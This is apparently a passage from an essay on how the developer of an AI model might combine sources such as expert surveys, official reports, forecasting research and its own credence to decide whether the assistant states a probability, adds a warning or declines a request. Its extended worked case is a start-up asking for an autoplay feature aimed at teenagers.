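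The proposal wouldn't have the force of law, and the FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final version. State Attorneys General (2026) rejected the proposal's premise, arguing that models aren't inherently unbiased and that correcting unlawful bias improves them. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, objected that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". So even within one country, elected officials disagree about who may define accuracy.

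China directly regulates companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, through Interim Measures in force since August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", keep out content that the state prohibits, such as calls to overthrow it, and take effective steps to make outputs more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms.

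A Chinese technical standard from 2024 adds numerical targets. Models should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set they ought to answer. For sensitive uses such as medical information, the standard lists content that seriously contradicts scientific common sense or mainstream opinion as a risk. This rule comes closer than the American rules to naming a source for contested claims, but it would count against a model that accepted a correct minority view, such as the one some aerosol scientists held in early 2020.

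AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) said that the American order mimics China's state-driven approach. Both allow a government to judge a model's answers. But a company can avoid the American order by not selling to federal agencies, while a Chinese provider would have to forgo serving the public to avoid the Measures.

### Stating, warning and declining

An assistant can tell the user its probability, add a warning to its help, or decline to help. These responses restrict the user to very different degrees, and legitimacy should count for more when the restriction is greater.

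A user who hears that a harm has a 0.35 probability can ignore the estimate, look for other opinions or argue. The assistant therefore needs little authority to state a probability, and accuracy and honesty should determine which number it gives. If an agency has reached a different conclusion, the assistant can report that as well. But an assistant that tells millions of people 0.35 could make public opinion more uniform than the evidence justifies. Giving a range and the main reasons for disagreement would reduce this risk without making the estimate less accurate.

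In the example with a benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 50, suppose a warning reduces the benefit by 0.5 because it annoys the user, but prevents a fifth of the harm. If p is the probability of harm, the warning is worth adding when p × 10 is more than 0.5, so when p is above 0.05. The three sources in that example gave 0.10, 0.35 and 0.60. Helping with a warning is better than plain help at all three, so the developer needn't decide whose number should govern that choice. The sources still disagree about whether to decline, which is better than helping with a warning when p is above about 0.24.

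Declining needs the most justification, because it takes away an option the user wanted and the law may allow. A developer could therefore have the assistant decline only when the expected harm is at least twice the benefit. The break-even credence would then rise from 0.2 to 0.4, so an assistant using 0.35 would help. If 0.35 is the right probability, the expected harm from helping with each such request exceeds the benefit by 7.5 units, which the developer would be accepting in order to leave the choice to the user.

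It matters a great deal who would bear the harm. An adult gardener who sprays his own roses has heard the probability and accepted the risk, so there is a strong case for informing him and then helping. The start-up's notifications, however, would go to teenagers who took no part in the conversation. Declining would impose the assistant's probability on the start-up, but if the assistant helps, the start-up's probability is imposed on the teenagers, who have no more reason to accept it than the start-up has to accept the assistant's.

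## Combining the sources: a worked case on social media and adolescents

Suppose the start-up comes back and asks the assistant to design an autoplay feature for its teenage users, so that a new video starts as soon as the last one ends. The developer can combine the sources for the probability of harm instead of picking one, though the rule for combining them may matter as much as the numbers that go in.

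### Four rules for combining

The simplest rule is to pool all three sources with a standard formula, such as the average. This limits the damage if a company or a government captures one source, because an equal-weight average moves by only a third of the change in that source's estimate. But it also keeps a third of any error in one source, even an error the developer already knows about. In 2021, it would have given a third of the weight to the World Health Organization's outdated view that COVID-19 wasn't airborne.

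Another rule is to start from one source and adjust it for stated reasons, such as a new study or a group the survey missed. Critics can then challenge each adjustment separately, which they can't do with a credence that a model formed from all the sources at once. The weakness is that two careful people who start from different sources and make modest adjustments can still end up on opposite sides of the break-even.

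A developer could instead choose the source by type of question. It might use a forecasting pipeline for events that resolve within months, specialists for disputes about causes, and official bodies for anything that depends on the law. This uses each source where its record or authority is strongest. But a single request often raises several types of question, and whoever classifies it can determine the answer by the category they pick.

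The last rule lets official findings set a minimum level of caution, while the model's credence governs above it:

p = the larger of the model's credence and the official floor

With a floor in place, a user who talks the model down from 0.35 to 0.05 lowers the probability only to the floor. But the rule corrects only underestimates. Suppose the evidence supports 0.2, the floor is also 0.2, and the model gives 0.1 half the time and 0.3 the other half. The floor raises every 0.1 to 0.2, so the average rises from 0.2 to 0.25. A floor based on an official false alarm also stays in place however strong the contrary evidence is. If a developer had set a floor from the CDC's 2025 page on vaccines and autism, its assistant might have refused to write vaccination reminders.

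### When three reports are really one

Under any of these rules, the developer has to decide how much weight to give agreement between sources. Suppose the claim has a prior probability of 0.2, and each of three reports would raise it to 0.5 on its own. The prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, so each report multiplies the odds by 4.

| What the reports rest on | Combined odds | Probability |
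|---|---|---|
| The same evidence | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 0.50 |
| Two share their evidence, one has its own | 0.25 × 4 × 4 = 4 | 0.80 |
| Three separate bodies of evidence | 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16 | 0.94 |

The reports look the same in all three rows. At a break-even credence of 0.6, the assistant should help in the first row and decline in the other two. A plain average gives 0.5 in every row, which is correct only when the reports share everything.

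Independence can also lower the answer. If a claim starts at 0.2 and each of three separate reports would on its own lower it to 0.1, together they lower it to about 0.02. Treating shared evidence as separate therefore makes an assistant overconfident whichever way the evidence points.

### What a model adds to an existing forecast

Research on hybrid forecasting, which combines a model's forecast with one from people or markets, offers some guidance on how much weight to give the model. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) took 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. Four open models from OpenAI and Meta made forecasts from the question alone, without searching or seeing the existing forecast. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts after recalibration. Combining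 the two still improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35%.

A less accurate source can help if its disagreements point towards the other source's mistakes. For one model, the combination is

combined forecast = g + λ(f − g)

where g is the existing forecast, f is the model's, and λ is how far to move towards the model. Suppose a market gives 0.70 to each of 100 events, a model gives 0.55, and 65 of the events happen. The market's Brier score is 0.230 and the model's is 0.2375, so the model is worse. But moving a third of the way towards it gives 0.65, which scores 0.2275 and beats both.

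Tiwari and colleagues estimated these weights from past outcomes. The models' combined weight averaged 0.20 for the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, and 0.03 for the quarter with the most. If a market is at 0.70 and a model is at 0.55, the combined estimate is 0.67 with the first weight and just under 0.70 with the second. Busy markets may already reflect most of the information in a model's forecast, though the comparison can't show that participation causes the difference.

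Tiwari and colleagues held out a later set of 1,173 questions as a check. The improvement on that set was about the same size, but its confidence interval included zero, so the gain is uncertain. The models were also much weaker than today's best, and a stronger model might deserve more weight.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that groups of models did substantially worse than an active prediction market. In an earlier experiment, groups of models were about as accurate as groups of people, but those people made their forecasts simultaneously, whereas market traders bet repeatedly and react to one another. A one-off survey of specialists is more like the groups of people in that experiment than like a market, so a model may have more to add to a survey than the market results suggest.

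Whether the model sees the other forecast also matters. In *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), models predicted which words companies would mention on earnings calls. Their forecasts were better calibrated when they received the market probability as a baseline to evaluate, and combining their forecasts with the market's improved accuracy further. But Tiwari and colleagues found that showing models the existing forecast roughly halved what they could add to it. Both results can hold, because seeing a good forecast can make a model more accurate but less independent. A developer who plans to pool the model's forecast with a survey should get the forecast before showing the model the survey.

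The developer can't estimate the weight λ for a contested harm because there are no outcomes to estimate it from. They would have to use a weight estimated from other questions and assume that the errors in a survey of psychologists are much like those in a betting market.

### Stating the claim about teenagers

The claim to test is that social media use causes a meaningful part of the decline in adolescent mental health. Here, "meaningful" means at least a tenth of the rise in adolescent depression since the early 2010s.

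Even a small increase in each teenager's risk could meet that threshold. Suppose depression rose from 100 to 160 cases per 1,000 teenagers, while heavy social media use went from none of them to half. A tenth of the rise is 6 cases. Heavy use would account for those if it raised a teenager's risk by about 8%, from 15.4% to 16.6%. If it doubled the risk, it would account for about 53 of the 60 extra cases.

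A sceptic who says the effect on each teenager is small may therefore still accept the claim. An 8% effect is also hard to distinguish from zero in most studies, which helps explain why the dispute has lasted.

### What the specialists agreed on

*A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media* (Capraro, Globig and colleagues, 2025) reports a Delphi study with more than 120 researchers from 11 disciplines. The organisers took 26 claims from *The Anxious Generation*, a 2024 book in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames phones and social media for much of the decline in adolescent mental health. The panel rated each claim, suggested evidence, and then judged the accuracy of a summary statement in up to three further rounds.

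Agreement with the final statements was very high, but many of them say that the evidence is weak:

| Subject | What the final statement says | Rated accurate or somewhat accurate |
|---|---|---|
| US adolescents | Mental health has declined over two decades | 99.2% |
| Sleep | Heavy use can cause some sleep problems, but how far it causes sleep deprivation is unclear | 97.6% |
| Attention | The evidence isn't robust enough to confirm a causal link | 97.4% |
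| Behavioural addiction | There is some preliminary correlational evidence and almost no experimental evidence | 92.2% |
| Minimum age of 16 | The evidence is insufficient to support or challenge a benefit | 93.7% |

Of the 111 specialists who gave a rating on the age limit, 104 (93.7%) agreed that there isn't enough evidence to tell whether it would help. An assistant that saw only "93.7%" beside the age limit could easily conclude that specialists are nearly certain it would. When the organisers asked for opinions instead, more than 56% thought such measures would generally be good for adolescents' mental health, and fewer than 21% thought they wouldn't.

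The statements on sleep show how hard it is to get from one agreed claim to another. Everyone who gave a rating accepted that chronic sleep deprivation can damage mental health. Combining this with the finding that heavy use can cause sleep problems does not establish that social media harms mental health through lost sleep, because the panel left open how far heavy use causes deprivation. Even if that link were established, it would show only that social media can cause harm, whereas the claim here is about how much of the decline it explains.

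None of the 26 claims covers that. The closest question came before the Delphi rounds, when 150 experts gave their view of the overall impact of smartphones and social media on adolescents' mental health. About 26% called it strongly or moderately negative, 4% called it positive, and 67% said it depended on context.

The panel received 250 critical comments from 60 named and five anonymous experts. Some objected that adolescents' self-reports are unreliable or that the measured effects on sleep are too weak. Others argued that troubled families do far more damage, or that depressed and abused teenagers use social media to find help.

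The organisers concede that sceptics may have been less likely to take part and more likely to drop out. They invited several well-known sceptics, including Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, but none of them is listed as an author. They may have answered anonymously. Haidt helped draft the claims, though he took no part in the data analysis or the first draft. Another version of the study, *A collective review on some potential negative impacts*, doesn't use "consensus" in its title.

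*From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025), which Przybylski co-wrote, argues that studies of digital harms to young people have consistent shortcomings, which researchers should fix before they study the effects of AI. If this is right, asking more specialists about the same studies won't help much.

### A warning, a review and a ban

Official American positions from 2023 differ. In May, the Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health, issued an advisory on social media and young people. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban* says the advisory reported that more than three hours of use a day can double the risk of problems such as depression and anxiety. That figure came from comparing heavier users with lighter ones, so although "can double" sounds causal, the gap could arise even if the apps have no effect,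 as in the earlier example about loneliness. The advisory itself said there wasn't enough evidence to decide whether social media was safe enough for children.

That December, the National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), an expert committee's review of the risks and benefits, concluded that existing research didn't support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, because a cause can be unproven and still worrying enough for a warning.

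A resource document for clinicians from the American Psychiatric Association (2026) also lists a benefit, increased connection, alongside possible damage to mental health. The H in the formula should therefore be the harm minus whatever good the app does for the same teenagers.

Australia went further than a warning and, since 10 December 2025, has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Its online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again about three months later. *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, while the share who had used one in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Sleep quality, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing didn't change.

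The drop in use amounts to about 35 of the 803 children, too few to show whether social media was doing much harm. Even if giving up social media cut a child's chance of depression from 16% to 11%, the drop would have prevented fewer than two cases in the survey. A result of "no change" was almost equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it should leave the probability about where it was.

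The eSafety Commissioner likewise says it is too early to assess whether the policy can work, and mainly blames the platforms. As the law's enforcer, it has a reason to blame them rather than the law. But the children's answers support blaming the platforms, since 50.2% of those who still had accounts said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age.

An independent study reached a similar result. According to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban*, researchers at the University of Newcastle followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 and found insufficient evidence of any substantial early effect. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms.

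Later rounds could be more informative. The regulator plans follow-ups at 12 and 24 months, with larger samples. HeadTopics' *Meta removes 1.5 million accounts in first year* reports that half of those removals came after July 2026, and that parliament has doubled the maximum fine. If 40% of the children stopped using the platforms, the same assumed effect would prevent about 16 cases in a sample of 803, which might be enough to detect.

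Like other precautionary rules, Australia's law is weak evidence about the harm. The specialists' statement on age limits implies that Australia acted before anyone had good evidence that a limit would help. Khaama Press also reports that Britain plans its own restrictions and that France's top court blocked a ban for under-15s, but the French ruling doesn't show that social media is safe.

### Turning the documents into probabilities

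The survey requires the most assumptions. Suppose experts who called the overall impact strongly negative would give the claim a probability of 0.9, those who called it moderately negative would give it 0.75, those who said neutral or positive would give it 0.05, and the few who were uncertain would give it 0.3. The result then depends on the two-thirds who answered "context-dependent". The mean is 0.35 if they would give the claim 0.2 on average, and 0.55 if they would give it 0.5.

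Suppose 30 sceptics who would each have given a probability of 0.1 did not take the survey. Including them lowers the bottom of the range from 0.35 to 0.31. The survey therefore supports a probability between 0.31 and 0.55, and most of that range comes from not knowing what one answer meant.

We assume that if the National Academies committee had thought the claim about as likely as not, it would have said so, which puts the top of its range at 45%. The committee didn't rule out an effect either, so we set the bottom at 5%. For the advisory, we use a range of 20% to 70%, assuming that a Surgeon General wouldn't warn the whole country about a harm he considered less than 20% likely, and would have called it established, or nearly so, above 70%. Australia's law supports only a lower bound, which we set at 10%.

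We assume the model's credence is 0.35, as in earlier examples, with a range of 0.25 to 0.45 to allow for different ways of asking. These numbers don't come from testing any model on this claim.

| Source | Main assumption | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Stipulated | 0.25–0.45 | 0.35 |
| Specialists, 2025 | "Context-dependent" means 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.31–0.55 | 0.43 |
| National Academies, 2023 | "Not supported" means less than even | 0.05–0.45 | 0.25 |
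| Surgeon General, 2023 | A warning means at least 0.2 | 0.20–0.70 | 0.45 |
| Australian law, 2025 | Legislators acted above 0.1 | 0.10 or more | None |

The midpoints of the two American official positions are further apart than those of the model and the specialists, so a developer who decides to "use the official position" still has most of the choice to make. The National Academies report is the better basis for a probability because its committee assessed the evidence on causation, while the advisory was meant to warn.

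### The autoplay request

Suppose the feature brings a benefit of 10 units, and the harm H is 100 units if the claim is true. H is already discounted for the chance that social media does its damage in ways autoplay doesn't affect, such as bullying. Let s, the share of the harm that wouldn't happen without the assistant's help, be 0.3. Helping then adds 30 units of harm if the claim is true, so the break-even credence is 10/30, or about 0.33.

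| Rule | Working | Credence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all three | Average of 0.35, 0.43 and 0.25 | 0.34 | Decline |
| Start from the National Academies | Multiply the odds by 1.3 for the later specialist panel | 0.30 | Help |
| Start from the specialists | Multiply the odds by 0.8 for the National Academies' doubts | 0.38 | Decline |
| Choose by type of question | A causal dispute, so use the specialists | 0.43 | Decline |
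| Official floor under the model | Larger of 0.35 and a floor of 0.20 from the advisory | 0.35 | Decline |

The decision depends on the starting point, even though both adjustments are reasonable. The adjustments are small because the committee and the panel drew on overlapping research. Averaging the estimates is no more robust here, because using the bottom of the specialists' range instead of the midpoint lowers the average to 0.30 and reverses the decision.

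Choosing by type has a less visible problem. Under this method, the probability should come from specialists because the dispute is about causes, but nobody asked these specialists about this claim, let alone about autoplay. The 0.43 comes mostly from how the developer interpreted "context-dependent".

Dependence between the sources matters more than the choice between averages. If the developer started from a prior of 0.2 and treated the model, the specialists and the National Academies as independent, their combined probability would be 0.68, twice the pooled figure of 0.34. If the feature added 20 units of harm instead of 30, the break-even probability would be 0.5, so the assistant would help at 0.34 and decline at 0.68. The lower figure reflects the evidence much better here, because the specialists suggested 1,400 references, many of which a committee reviewing the field or a model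 trained on it would also have encountered.

For many versions of the request, though, the developer doesn't need a single probability. The ranges in the table run from 0.05 to 0.70, and at every value in that span, helping is better if it adds less than about 14 units of harm and worse if it adds more than 200. If the developer uses only the midpoints, which run from 0.25 to 0.45, the choice of source changes the decision only when helping adds between about 22 and 40 units.

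The value of s can settle the decision without an estimate of p. Autoplay is already common in video apps, and the start-up's engineers could probably copy it without help. If s is 0.1 instead of 0.3, helping adds only 10 units of harm and is no worse than declining, whatever the credence. A developer would settle more requests by spending a few days checking how easily companies build the feature without an assistant than by spending months on a better survey.

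*New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones*, a post about the survey in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, argues that whether the evidence justifies protective action depends on who is deciding and what standard of proof they choose. The break-even credence of 0.33 is one such standard. It is far lower than the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt", which an unproven cause would fail.

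The assistant can also change the design. Suppose it offers autoplay that switches off in the evening, which reduces the benefit by 1 unit but prevents 60% of the added harm, mostly by protecting sleep. The expected result is 9 − 12p, compared with 10 − 30p for the original feature and 0 for declining. The evening cut-off is better than the original when p is above about 0.06, and better than declining when p is below 0.75. That covers almost the whole range from 0.05 to 0.70, so the National Academies, the Surgeon General and the specialists could all support the same design while keeping their different probabilities.

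This depends on whether the cut-off prevents 60% of the harm. If it prevented only 20%, the result would be 9 − 24p, which is better than declining only when p is below about 0.38, and the sources would disagree again. It would then be useful to ask specialists the narrower question of how much sleep teenagers lose to evening autoplay, which a trial could answer within months. Regulation might also produce evidence on particular features. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) covers risk assessments and protections for children under a proposed Australian law.
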